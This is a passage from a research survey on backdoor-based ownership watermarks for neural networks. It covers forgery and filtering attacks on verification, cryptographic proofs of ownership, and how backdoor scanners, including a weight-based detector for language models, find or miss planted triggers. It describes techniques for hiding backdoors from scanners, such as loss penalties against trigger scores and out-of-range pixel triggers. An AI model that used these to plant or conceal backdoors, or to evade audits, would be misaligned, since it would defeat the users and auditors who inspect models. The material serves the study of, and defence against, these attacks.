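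The researchers tried this with eight patterns from six watermarking methods, on CIFAR-10 and a 100,000-image subset of ImageNet, with two image classifiers. Across the 32 combinations, the forged pattern's success rate was at most 1.2 percentage points below the original's and at most 5.9 points above it (86.9% against 81.0%). The statistical test meant to prove ownership also failed to distinguish the two. For a cross on CIFAR-10, the p-value was about 10^−173 for both the original and the forgery. For a faint line, it was 5 × 10^−54 for the original and 10^−121 for the forgery, which made the forgery look like stronger evidence of ownership. Neither pattern affected an unmarked model.

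The researchers also prove that any scheme that tests only behaviour is open to forgery. This follows from how they define a successful forgery. It must have the same effect as the original pattern on every input, so a test of effects can't tell the two apart. The evidence that near-equivalents are easy to find comes from the experiments. The forgery method works less well if the forger can identify fewer than about 80% of the marked images, and the researchers tried it only on datasets with a single watermark.

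Even with a forged pattern, the company would still have to explain why its model responds to the publisher's pattern. It would have to argue that the publisher derived that pattern from the model. The publisher can refute this by registering a fingerprint of the pattern with a timestamping service before releasing the dataset, which shows that the pattern is older than the model. Zhiying Li and colleagues recommend this, and Liu and colleagues say that such a record makes all three kinds of forgery ineffective, since a forger needs the model, which appears only after the owner has registered. Old copies of the dataset on other people's computers might serve the same purpose.

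In practice, few owners have such a record. Zhiying Li and colleagues say that publishers seldom register watermarks because of cost and complexity, and that most datasets are available at a link. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no model with a timestamp.

Dates can also fail if two dishonest parties cooperate, as Fang-Qi Li, Shi-Lin Wang and Yun Zhu (2022) describe in *Solving the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network Watermarks*. One party registers a list of inputs and answers at an early date, without having any model. The other later runs a stolen model as a service set up to return those answers. When the real owner complains, the first party produces its registration, which predates the owner's. The paper concludes that a watermark can't combine black-box verification, a publicly known method and a trustworthy date. A judge with access to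 the service's internals could discover the arrangement. A judge could also require each claimant to register a model that gives the listed answers, which would at least force the first party to build one.

Their paper is mainly about a simpler tactic. A thief who has seen the owner's proof once can put a filter in front of the stolen model to recognise the owner's test inputs and return a different answer. The model stays unchanged, and ordinary customers notice nothing. A filter for a fixed trigger set needs only the list of inputs, while a filter for a pattern trigger can learn to recognise inputs that the owner has never shown before.

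Fang-Qi Li and colleagues measure how well a watermark resists such filters with the score

2 · (1 − AUC)

where AUC is the probability that the best filter rates a random trigger as more suspicious than a random normal query. A score of 0 means that the filter is perfect, and 1 that it does no better than chance. They trained several filters on up to 500 triggers and as many normal images, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Triggers made with random noise or a visible stamp scored 0.00. Nearly invisible alterations scored 0.06, and images with impossible pixel values 0.08.

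The proposed remedy uses ordinary training images as triggers. The owner computes each image's preset label from the image and a key that identifies the owner, and each label after the first also depends on the images before it. The owner publishes the key and a short cryptographic summary of the images in advance, but keeps their order hidden. During the test, the owner sends the images in shuffled order and reveals the correct order only afterwards, so the thief can't work out in time which answers the owner expects. This scheme scored 0.99. With 100 such triggers, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 92.49%, about the same as with the other four kinds. But once the owner has shown the images to a court, a thief who learns of them can block those exact images, so a second proof would probably need new ones.

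Filters can also protect lawful users. An operator who knows that a stamp triggers a backdoor can reject inputs that carry it. The scores for visible stamps suggest that this would be easy for digital images, though a sticker photographed at an angle may be harder to catch. But the owner would have to tell every operator what the trigger is, and some of them may be the thieves the watermark was meant to catch.

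## Whether proving ownership must disclose the trigger

An owner can prove ownership without disclosing the trigger, but each of the main methods has a serious drawback. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the trigger best, but they require the suspect model's parameters, which a thief won't hand over. Methods that work through an ordinary online service either lack a proof that the trigger stays secret or depend on a component that a thief can delete. Most measurements come from small image classifiers.

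### What a plain test gives away

In a plain black-box test, the owner sends the triggers to the suspect service as queries, and the operator can log every one. A marked model returns the owner's preset labels, so after a single test the operator of a stolen model has everything needed to retrain the mark away. Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, raised this objection to the abstract-image watermark in the year it appeared. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroMark*, make the same point about datasets. They say existing tests assume that verification is private and happens only once, although a thief can update the model at any time.

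A lawsuit spreads the secret further because, as Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *ZKROWNN*, an owner may have to show the evidence to several parties before trial. Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025), in *PVMark*, describe a similar dilemma for watermarks in generated text: others can remove or forge the mark if the owner reveals the secret key, but outsiders have little reason to believe the test if the owner withholds it. If a fixed trigger set leaks, the owner mainly loses evidence, but a leaked pattern trigger also lets everyone who sees it control the model's answers.

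Keeping individual triggers secret may not be enough if a thief running the stolen network can recognise the type of image used. Hitaj and Mancini propose a detector trained on equal numbers of ordinary photographs and abstract images, some computer-generated and some collected online. The thief builds it from the stolen network's parameters and doesn't need any of the owner's triggers. When the detector flags a query, the service returns a random label, since a refusal might look suspicious.

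### Sealed lists and staged release

Adi and colleagues protect the list before a dispute with commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. To commit to a value x, the owner combines it with a random string r and publishes the result:

c = Com(x, r)

Nobody can work out x from c, and the owner can't later claim that c contained something else. To open the commitment, the owner reveals x and r, and anyone can check that they give c. Without the random string r, a stranger could compute the result for each of ten possible labels and see which one matched c.

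The first of the scheme's three algorithms, KeyGen, commits separately to each of the n secret images and each of their labels, making 2n commitments. The images, labels and random strings form the secret marking key. The commitments form the verification key, which the owner publishes with a date, for example on a blockchain. Mark uses only the images and labels. Verify uses the whole marking key because it needs the random strings to check that the commitments open correctly.

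Once a commitment is opened, its trigger can't be relied on as proof again. The verifier has to see the image and label to check them, and could then retrain a copy of the model to forget them or pass them to someone who will. Adi and colleagues therefore call the scheme privately verifiable, meaning it can convince a judge who keeps the triggers confidential. The commitments don't protect the images from the operator of a remote service, who sees them as soon as the owner sends them.

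One remedy is for the owner to plant several trigger sets at the start and reveal a different one in each dispute. The revealed sets don't give away the others, since the owner chose every label at random. Even a small set can provide strong evidence. Suppose the owner divides 100 images into five sets of 20. In a ten-class task, an unrelated model would match the chosen labels on 10 or more of 20 images only about seven times in a million, so even a copy that matched only half a set would stand out.

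The number of disputes is still limited, because a model can hold only so many triggers before its accuracy suffers. An owner who runs out of triggers can't do much about copies already stolen, which won't contain any new set. In retraining tests by Adi and colleagues, marks added to a finished network were generally easier to remove than marks planted from the start. The thief can also learn from the first set what kind of image to filter out.

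An owner who shows only a few triggers and saves the rest for later disputes also has a weaker case against a thief who runs several stolen models and returns the majority answer. Hitaj and Mancini tried this attack with seven networks that read handwritten digits, each marked with its own ten abstract images. On average, an owner could confirm at most 25.5% of the triggers, or 34% when the thief used three networks. At 25.5%, a set of 20 triggers would give about five matches, and an unrelated ten-class model reaches five or more about 4% of the time. A full list of 100 would give about 25 matches, which is far beyond chance.

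### Proofs that keep the list sealed

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Adi and colleagues outlined how to use one so that an owner could use the same triggers in any number of disputes. This is difficult because Verify must check that the labels are wrong, which requires a person to see the images.

Their solution is to sacrifice some of the images. Suppose the owner commits to 400 images and their labels. The owner puts all the commitments through a hash function, which turns them into an unpredictable string of bits, and the bits select about half of the images. The owner opens those for anyone to inspect and trains only the other half into the model. If the owner included k images with correct labels, each had an even chance of being opened, so the chance that all of them escaped is

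P = 2^(−k)

For k = 100, this probability is less than one in 10^30. If every opened label is wrong, at least 100 of the roughly 200 unopened images almost certainly have wrong labels too.

The owner and verifier then write the remaining checks as a circuit, a fixed series of simple calculations. The model and the commitments are public, while the unopened images, their labels and the random strings are the owner's secret input. The circuit returns 1 only if the commitments open correctly and the model gives enough of the preset labels. The owner proves that the secret input makes the circuit return 1, and the verifier learns nothing else about that input. But the verifier needs the model, because it is part of the circuit. Adi and colleagues left a version efficient enough for practical use as an open problem.

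Sheybani and colleagues built a working system, ZKROWNN, for a different kind of mark. It is a string of 32 bits hidden in the network's activations, the intermediate values it calculates on the way to an answer. The owner runs secret trigger inputs through the network as far as the marked layer and averages the activations there into a list of numbers μ. A secret matrix A converts the averages into bits:

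bit j = 1 if sigmoid((μ · A)_j) ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The owner then proves that the extracted bits match the mark within a permitted error rate. The suspect model and the permitted error rate are public, while the triggers, the matrix, the mark and the choice of layer stay secret. The owner does the calculation without using the suspect's service, so its operator never sees a trigger.

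| | Handwritten-digit network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| One-time setup | 68.4 seconds | 32.4 seconds |
| Making the proof | 45.1 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Data each verifier needs first | 16 MB | 35 KB |
| Checking the proof | 29.4 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

Anyone with the verifier's key can check the proof, and the owner has to make it only once. But these networks are tiny. The digit reader has about 670,000 parameters, and the proof covers only its first hidden layer. The researchers still had to calculate part of that layer in advance because a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory couldn't handle the full proof. Marks in deeper layers take more work to prove, and a backdoor watermark shows up in the final label, so its proof would have to cover the whole network. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale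 Applications*, a 2025 paper from the same research group (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues), still described an extension to large language models only as a possibility.

ZKROWNN also needs a trusted party to run the setup, because anyone who kept the random values from it could forge proofs. A bigger weakness is that the published circuit doesn't tie the secret inputs to an earlier date. A dishonest claimant could run any images and any matrix through the public model, read off the resulting 32 bits and call them the mark. Sheybani and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the owner follows the protocol. Dated commitments, which the 2018 design checks inside its circuit, would be a better safeguard.

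Neither system helps while the thief keeps the model behind an online service. A court could order the thief to hand over the model, but the judge would then have to confirm that it was the one the service used. Comparing its outputs with the service's on many ordinary inputs might settle this.

Duan and colleagues' proof does not require the model's parameters, but it works only for marks in generated text. In the systems they study, a secret key and the preceding words determine which possible next words are "green", and the language model slightly favours those words. Marked text therefore contains more green words than chance would produce. The proof shows that the owner counted these words correctly, without revealing the key. To reduce the computation, Duan and colleagues replace the usual random-number generator with a hash function and combine the checks on many words into one. They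 implement the method for three text watermarks, including SynthID-Text.

This could help an owner whose service's output appears elsewhere without permission. It is much less useful against someone who steals the model file, because the mark comes from the software that chooses each word, and the thief can run the same parameters with ordinary software to produce unmarked text.

### Queries that don't contain the trigger

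ZeroMark (Guo et al.) tests whether a service's model was trained on a marked dataset, using only the labels the service returns. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label. In a marked model, adding the trigger moves almost any photograph into the target label's region. The trigger therefore points across that region's boundary, and the shortest path across should point partly in the same direction. The owner can measure the direction of that path without adding the trigger to any image.

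The owner starts with an ordinary photograph from another class and searches for the nearest image on the boundary, where the model is undecided between the target label and another one. The owner then makes many small random changes to the boundary image and notes which of them produce the target label. Averaging the changes, with a plus sign for those that do and a minus sign for the rest, gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the target label gains most quickly. The owner compares this gradient g with the secret pattern t, using only the part of the image that the pattern covers:

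similarity = (g · t) / (|g| |t|)

A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. To allow for accidental resemblance, the owner subtracts the average similarity to several random patterns of the same shape. The owner repeats this with 500 photographs, then uses a t-test (a standard test of whether two averages differ) to compare the highest scores for the target label with the highest for other labels.

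Guo and colleagues prove that the similarity approaches 1 as the search continues, if the number of marked training images grows without limit. In practice it was much lower. With a small patch on CIFAR-10, the highest similarity scores averaged 0.102 for the target label and 0.028 for the others. Most individual scores in the two groups overlapped, so the test uses only the highest. The table shows the gap between the two groups for an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-10.

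| Dataset watermark | Gap, trained on marked data | Gap, unmarked model | p-value, trained on marked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.081 | 0.013 | 10^−45 |
| Faint blended pattern | 0.35 | 0.013 | 10^−67 |
| Slight warping | 0.102 | 0.012 | 10^−53 |
| Domain watermark | 0.071 | 0.014 | 10^−12 |

The results were similar for a 34-layer classifier on Tiny-ImageNet, where every p-value for a model trained on marked data was 10^−49 or less. The test produced no false positives, as unmarked models and models with somebody else's watermark had p-values of 0.74 or higher.

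ZeroMark's queries also resembled the triggers much less than ordinary verification images do. One measure was mutual information, which shows how much one set of images reveals about another. For the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, it was 64.3 for images with the trigger, 18.1 for ZeroMark's queries and 15.9 for untouched photographs. Weakening the trigger reduced the score only to 54.8, and distorting it only to 56.6.

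These figures show that a single query contains little of the trigger, but the operator sees every query and answer. The owner calculates the gradients from these alone, so the operator can calculate them too. Although the operator lacks the secret pattern to compare them with, averaging hundreds of gradients might reveal part of it. Guo and colleagues report that ZeroMark resists the adaptive attacks they tried, but acknowledge that they haven't proved a thief can't recover the pattern.

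ZeroMark takes about 30 minutes to verify ownership on CIFAR-10. It also sends many nearly identical images, which an operator could learn to notice. Because it needs one preset target label, it doesn't work for watermarks with random labels or, by the same logic, for a list of abstract images that each have their own label. The experiments cover only convolutional image classifiers. Guo and colleagues expect ZeroMark to extend to text, but that would first require a good way to find boundary examples among sentences, which can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can.

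### Triggers that nobody else can make

Another approach lets the operator see the triggers but stops the operator from using them to create new ones. A secret key alone doesn't achieve this. *NWaaS* (2025), a proposed watermarking service with a public test procedure, derives its triggers from a key that only the owner holds. Poursiami and colleagues (October 2026) also generate their secret inputs and labels from a key. The key prevents outsiders from predicting the triggers, but the owner still reveals each trigger by sending it. In Poursiami and colleagues' scheme, the model has to memorise every trigger during training, so the owner can't use the key to produce new ones for a copy already in circulation.

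Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*, solve this by leaving the model alone. They put a separate module beside it, inside the software that receives customers' queries. The module looks for a message authentication code, a short tag calculated from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid tag for a new message. In their language-model example, the owner writes a prompt x and sends

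trigger = x followed by Mac(k, x)

where k is the key. The module separates the tag from the prompt and checks it. If the tag is valid, the service replaces the model's answer with an ownership statement. Otherwise, the customer receives the model's normal answer.

Zhao and colleagues call such triggers unlearnable, meaning that even someone who obtains valid triggers for many prompts they choose has only a negligible chance of making one for a different prompt. The owner can make a new trigger for every test. An old trigger still works if someone resends it, but it produces only an ownership statement.

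The operator can still interfere with the test. A tag converted directly into text looks like gibberish, so a dishonest operator could spot it and send the query to another model. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe a version that hides the tag in natural-looking text. At each step, a rule divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the next word comes from one half to encode a 0 or the other to encode a 1. The reply carries its ownership message in a similar way. An operator might also save a genuine reply and reuse it for a similar question, and the researchers suggest adding timestamps to prevent this.

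The module suits its intended case, in which a company pays for access to a model and resells it as its own. The model's owner still runs the software, so the reseller can't remove the module. But a thief who takes only the parameters gets a model with no watermark, and one who also takes the module gets the secret key, because the same key is needed to make and check this kind of tag.

A digital signature solves the second problem. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key that is no help in making new ones. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, use this for image classifiers, adapting a theoretical design by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. A signature checker runs beside the classifier. If V is the preset answer and f is the classifier, the combined system gives

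output(x) = V(x) if the signature on x is valid, and f(x) otherwise

Someone who has seen any reasonable number of signed triggers provably can't make another, as long as the signature method is secure. In a test, the triggers were 100 pictures of handwritten digits, each with a label calculated from the picture and a secret key. With valid signatures, the system returned the preset label for all 100. Without them, it did so for 14% on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet because the classifier was unchanged.

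This removes much of the danger of a leaked trigger, but the auditor and the owner must still be trusted. The independent auditor runs the test and receives the triggers, their labels and the valid signatures. The owner can sign new inputs at any time and so keeps a working backdoor, which means users have to trust the owner not to use it. The watermark also doesn't survive model extraction, because a thief's ordinary queries never activate the checker. Ngo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries or requiring users to identify themselves.

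They also prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, as long as the signature checker stays in place. But the thief they describe, who obtains the model through malware or an insider, could delete the checker. Ngo and colleagues hope to extend their schemes to cases where others can inspect the whole model. Goldwasser and colleagues have designed a backdoor that stays hidden even under full inspection, but only for models trained with random Fourier features. A watermark of that kind would be much harder for a thief to remove, and an auditor looking for backdoors would have no practical way to find it.

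## Whether backdoor scanners flag ownership marks

Scanners often find ownership marks that use a small patch, but they tend to miss other kinds. They also flag some models that have no backdoor. An owner may welcome a missed mark, since a thief can run the same scanner, but a miss also means that a lawful user's inspection has passed a model with a working backdoor. Most of the measurements come from small image classifiers.

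### How Neural Cleanse works

A backdoor scanner inspects a model for signs of a backdoor without needing to know the trigger. Most of the results below come from Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It uses trigger inversion, an optimisation search for a small input change that forces a given output. The auditor needs the model's parameters and some ordinary images.

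The search takes each label in turn as a possible target and puts the same patch on every image. It can adjust the patch's colours Δ and its mask m, which here is 1 where the patch replaces the image and 0 where the image stays. Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, restate the method as a search for the m and Δ that minimise

L(f(x'), y_t) + λ · |m|

across all the images, where x' is an ordinary image with the patch added. The first term is small when the network f returns the target label y_t. The second penalises large patches, since |m| is the sum of the mask's values: a patch that fully covers nine pixels has size 9. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The network's parameters stay fixed, and only the patch changes.

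A large enough patch can force almost any label, even in a network without a backdoor, because it can hide most of the picture. A backdoor gives one label a shortcut, so a much smaller patch is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the patch sizes for all the labels and calculates an anomaly index for each:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A label is suspicious if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

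Suppose a ten-class model gives patch sizes of 10, 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 55. The median is 49.5, and the median distance from it (the MAD) is 2.5. The first label has an index of 39.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 10.7. The auditor now has a suspected target label and a rough copy of the trigger. The label with size 55 has an index of only 1.5. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would give the first label a score of about 2.9, because the tiny patch would inflate the standard deviation.

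### Marks that scanners find

This search is designed to recover small patches. In *MOVE*, Yiming Li and colleagues marked two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for 20 ImageNet classes, using a white square in the bottom right corner of the image. The patches they recovered from both classifiers contained a similar square or its mirror image. The mirroring may come from training, since at least the CIFAR-10 training flipped some images at random.

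The researchers also tried STRIP, a filter that checks individual inputs. It overlays other pictures on a suspicious image and measures how much the model's predictions vary, using entropy. A strong trigger forces the same label despite the overlays, so the predictions hardly change. Average entropy was 0.01 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for images with the white square. For the researchers' own mark, which leaves training labels correct, it was 1.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on ImageNet. STRIP only works on an image that contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a running service than for inspecting a model before use.

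*OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023) reports Neural Cleanse scores for networks with a conventional mark, networks with no mark, and networks with the paper's own mark, which stays inactive until the owner makes a secret change to the parameters. A negative deviation in the table means the recovered patch was smaller than the median.

| Data | Model | Success rate of recovered patch | Patch size | Deviation |
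|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Conventional mark | 100% | 2.2 | −3.44 |
| Handwritten digits | No mark | 99.91% | 77.7 | 0.03 |
| Handwritten digits | OVLA mark | 99.92% | 47.6 | 1.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conventional mark | 99.71% | 7.5 | −1.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | No mark | 0.01% | 71.8 | 1.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | OVLA mark | 0.08% | 31.9 | 0.19 |

A patch could control even the unmarked digit reader almost perfectly, so the patch's size matters. That patch was about 36 times the size of the one for the marked network. Fu and Li count a model as backdoored if the patch works on more than 90% of images and the deviation is below −1. Both models with conventional marks meet those conditions, and no other model does.

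The CIFAR-10 result is uncertain. If the deviation uses the same scale as the anomaly index, a score of 1.36 would be below the usual threshold of 2, and Neural Cleanse would not flag the mark. Fu and Li also give only one result per row, so the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. They cite Adi and colleagues for the conventional mark but verify it by adding a pattern to inputs, so the scan doesn't show that Neural Cleanse can find a mark based on a list of abstract images.

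A recovered patch can help remove a watermark even if it doesn't resemble the original trigger. Aiken and colleagues watermarked classifiers by printing a word over some training images, then used Neural Cleanse's search to reconstruct the trigger. The recovered patch looked nothing like the word to a human, but they used it to find and reset the neurons that responded more strongly to images with the patch than to plain ones. They then retrained the network with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this cut the mark's success rate from 100% to 1.4% and ordinary accuracy from 90.24% to 87.65%, using only 0.6% as many images as the original training set. On handwritten digits, the success rate fell from 100% to 0.01%.

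So the search had found something close enough to the learned trigger for a thief to remove the mark. But the experiment doesn't give a detection rate, because its thief assumes every model has a mark and cleans them all.

The same procedure also worked against the list of 100 abstract images from Adi and colleagues. The share of images that received their preset labels fell from 100% to 7%, below the 12% that Aiken and colleagues allow for an unmarked network. This needed more data, equal to 10.8% of the original training set, and accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. The result isn't good evidence that the scanner found the list, since resetting and retraining half of the network's layers might have erased it without a correct reconstruction. Aiken and colleagues say that earlier methods of detecting and removing backdoors tend to fail on unrelated images and noise patterns.

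An auditor can also look for a mark without reconstructing any trigger. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained many digit-recognition models, some marked and some not. They then trained a small network to tell marked models from unmarked ones using each model's first-layer parameters and the average activity of each of its layers on ordinary images.

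For marks made of printed text, a detector trained on 294 models classified all 33 test models correctly. For noise marks, it needed only 113 training models and again made no mistakes. The marked and unmarked models differed visibly in the average values of their first-layer parameters, which suggests that a mark can leave traces even if its trigger is hard to reconstruct.

The test is impractical for most lawful users because it requires training hundreds of accurate models for a task, and anyone who can do that has little need for someone else's model. Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest that a third party could offer the detector as a service. That detector would still have to recognise marks and network designs outside its training set, but these experiments covered only handwritten digits. Even for digits, the true error rate could be as high as about 9% given 33 correct answers out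 of 33.

### Marks that scanners miss

Neural Cleanse searches for one small change, made with valid pixel values, that causes the model to give every image the same label. It also assumes that most other labels are free of backdoors, since otherwise the small change wouldn't stand out. An owner can hide a mark by violating any of these assumptions.

Huiying Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, do it with impossible pixel values. Their networks expect numbers between 0 and 1. The owner replaces a block of the input, usually 6 × 6 pixels, with a pattern of 2,000 and −2,000 calculated from a digital signature. The network learns to return a preset label for this block and to ignore the block with the signs reversed. The training loss has three parts:

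loss = L(f(x), y) + α · L(f(x with block), y*) + β · L(f(x with reversed block), y)

Here y is the true label, y* is the preset label, and α and β weight the two added training objectives. The first block is a pattern trigger that worked on 100% of test inputs in all six tasks, which included image, speech and movement data. The reversed block is meant to stop a thief from adding a second mark, because training the network to ignore a different block disrupts its ordinary classifications. Each average in the table covers ten models. The adapted scanner also searches values between −2,000 and 2,000.

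| Task | Labels | Unmarked, original scanner | Marked, original scanner | Unmarked, adapted scanner | Marked, adapted scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Faces | 1,283 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Movement data | 6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

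With the original scanner, the marked models looked less likely to contain a backdoor than the unmarked ones in four of the six tasks. Widening the range didn't help. The adapted scanner flagged 6 of the 60 marked models and 11 of the 60 unmarked ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It named the wrong target label for all six marked models it flagged, so it identified no mark correctly.

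Huiying Li and colleagues then tried ABS, which stimulates neurons inside the network one at a time and checks for abnormal outputs. It detected no mark in any of the ten marked CIFAR-10 models. The developers of ABS ran their own version on two traffic-sign models and also found no marks.

This mark is hard to find in the model, but the owner's test inputs are easy to spot. An ordinary image file can't store a pixel value of 2,000, so the owner can test only a service that accepts raw numbers. Fang-Qi Li and colleagues' filters for recognising such test inputs separated images with impossible pixel values from normal queries almost perfectly. A lawful user can also disable the trigger by limiting inputs to between 0 and 1, which changes no legitimate image. The scanner's failure therefore matters less for this mark than for one that works with ordinary pixel values.

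Triggers that differ from image to image violate the assumption that every triggered image contains the same patch. *Who Leaked the Model?* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses such triggers in federated learning, where many institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. A central server gives each institution a copy with its own mark, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. When the marks used simple patches in a trial with 100 participants, the server couldn't reliably tell apart the marks of at least 87% of them, because the same copy also responded to other participants' triggers.

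Their solution is a separate network that hides each participant's key in a set of unrelated images, altering each image differently. While adding the mark, the server replaces the classifier's last layer with a private decoder that reads the key, then restores the original layer before sending out the copy. An institution that runs Neural Cleanse on its copy would search the ordinary labels for a shared patch, but the mark relies on neither those labels nor a shared patch. This is good reason to expect the scan to miss the mark, though it is weaker evidence than a measured detection rate.

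A list of abstract images with random labels should be difficult for these scanners to find, for much the same reason. Images that share a label have no pattern in common, so no small patch represents the list. A pattern trigger with random target labels should be difficult to find too, because it doesn't make any one label easier to force than the others. Yiming Li and colleagues likewise say that this type of scanner is based on the assumption that there is one trigger for all images and one target label. When they scanned their own mark, the scanner recovered meaningless patterns.

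A clean scan is therefore a poor measure of the risk to users. A scan can miss a fairly harmless list of abstract images, but it also misses the block of extreme values, which works on any input unless the service checks the range of input values.

### False alarms on clean models

In the piracy-resistance experiments, the original scanner gave the unmarked traffic-sign models an average index of 2.1, above the threshold. The face-recognition models averaged 2.0. A lawful user who rejected every model above the threshold would have rejected some clean ones.

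One cause of false alarms is the number of labels, because each label is another chance for a clean model to look suspicious. If patch sizes followed a bell curve, any one label in a clean model would have a 2.3% chance of having a patch far enough below the median size to be suspicious. If the labels were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21% with ten labels and about 63% with 43. Real patch sizes may not follow a bell curve, so the actual rates could differ.

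Some classes are also easier to imitate than others. If a few distinctive pixels are enough to suggest a particular road sign, a small patch can make the model predict that sign even if nobody planted a backdoor. This is called a natural backdoor. Huiying Li and colleagues think that natural backdoors explain the adapted scanner's 11 false alarms, since a wider range of pixel values gives the search more ways to find one. Attackers can exploit some natural backdoors, so the scanner may have found real weaknesses even though nobody planted them.

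False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 models, ten of which have a mark, with a scanner that finds every mark but also flags clean models at the adapted scanner's rate of 11 in 60. The scanner would flag the ten marked models and about 180 clean ones, so about 19 of every 20 flagged models would be clean.

The search may be less reliable on deeper networks. In Fu and Li's tests, the conventional mark stood out much more in a three-layer digit reader than in the CIFAR-10 classifier, which used a version of the 16-layer VGG design. The two networks also had different training data, so depth may not be the only reason.

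A scanner that correctly flags a backdoored model may still recover the wrong patch, because of the trigger generalisation that Ya and colleagues measured. An auditor who blocks only that patch may therefore leave the owner's trigger working.

### Scanning language models

Triggers are harder to find in text than in images, partly because there are so many possible phrases. Snigdha Chandan Khilar, an independent researcher, reviews several attempts in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. In one competition, optimisation-based searches recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly as well as picking sentences at random. A newer method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, using 510 different settings for generating text. Both approaches require the auditor to run the suspect model.

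The paper's own detector reads only the suspect's parameters. It compares a fine-tuned model with a trusted reference model built from the same base. For each token (a word or part of a word), it measures how strongly the difference between the two models would affect a layer that receives that token:

score(k) = average of |(W_suspect − W_reference) · x(k)|

Here x(k) is the signal that the layer normally receives for token k, measured on the trusted base model. The matrices W are the ones that process this signal first, and the average runs over those in one part of a layer. A high score alone means little, because fine-tuning tends to affect many of the same tokens whatever the task. Between two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The detector therefore standardises each score:

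z(k) = (score(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The detector computes the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) by comparing clean fine-tuned models with one another, which requires at least five clean models. It then scores each token by its highest z in the early layers and reports the top token, ignoring punctuation and short fragments. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The reported token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families.

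The detector decides whether a model has any backdoor by comparing the model's highest z with a threshold, which is the highest value from clean models not used for calibration. Backdoored SmolLM2 models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold, GPT-2 models 1.96 to 6.95 times, and Qwen2.5 models 1.34 to 4.52 times. The Qwen2.5 threshold came from a single clean model.

Differences in training can cause false alarms here too. The detector at first flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). Rescaling the parameter changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. But with only six clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 39%.

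These results don't directly cover ownership marks, because the planted backdoors all made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. But the score depends on which tokens the early layers have learned to detect, not on what the model does next, so a phrase that triggers the output "Model by TeamX" might raise the score in much the same way if the owner added the mark by fine-tuning. The auditor would then know a likely trigger word but would have to run the model to see its effect.

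An owner who trains a model from scratch could put the mark in the base model. The comparison would then fail because the auditor's reference would contain the same mark, and subtracting one set of parameters from the other would remove most of the evidence. The filter on short fragments and punctuation also means that a trigger made only of digits or symbols could never be the named token, and some language-model marks use rare strings of that kind.

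Owners could also hide a mark from this detector on purpose. One experiment added a penalty for high trigger scores to the training loss. The detector then didn't identify the trigger in any of the eight models, although the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't fall. An owner who wants to hide a mark from thieves has a reason to use this method, but it would also hide the mark from lawful users.

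A flag doesn't prove that the backdoor still works. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor during further training, but the detector still ranked a trigger token first. A customer who has removed an ownership mark could therefore keep getting alarms about it.

None of the models in the main tests had more than about half a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Another detector that uses only a model's parameters separated clean and backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters (AUC 1.00), but its AUC fell to 0.65 at 7 billion, so a clean result at that size would give a lawful user little reassurance.

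## Whether an audit can tell a mark from a malicious backdoor

An audit can sometimes show what a backdoor does, but seldom why somebody planted it. An owner and an attacker can use the same patch with the same target label, and then nothing in the model distinguishes the ownership mark from a malicious backdoor. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as a record the owner made before releasing the model. Cryptographers have also proved that in some specially built networks no feasible inspection would reveal a backdoor.

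### The auditor's dilemma

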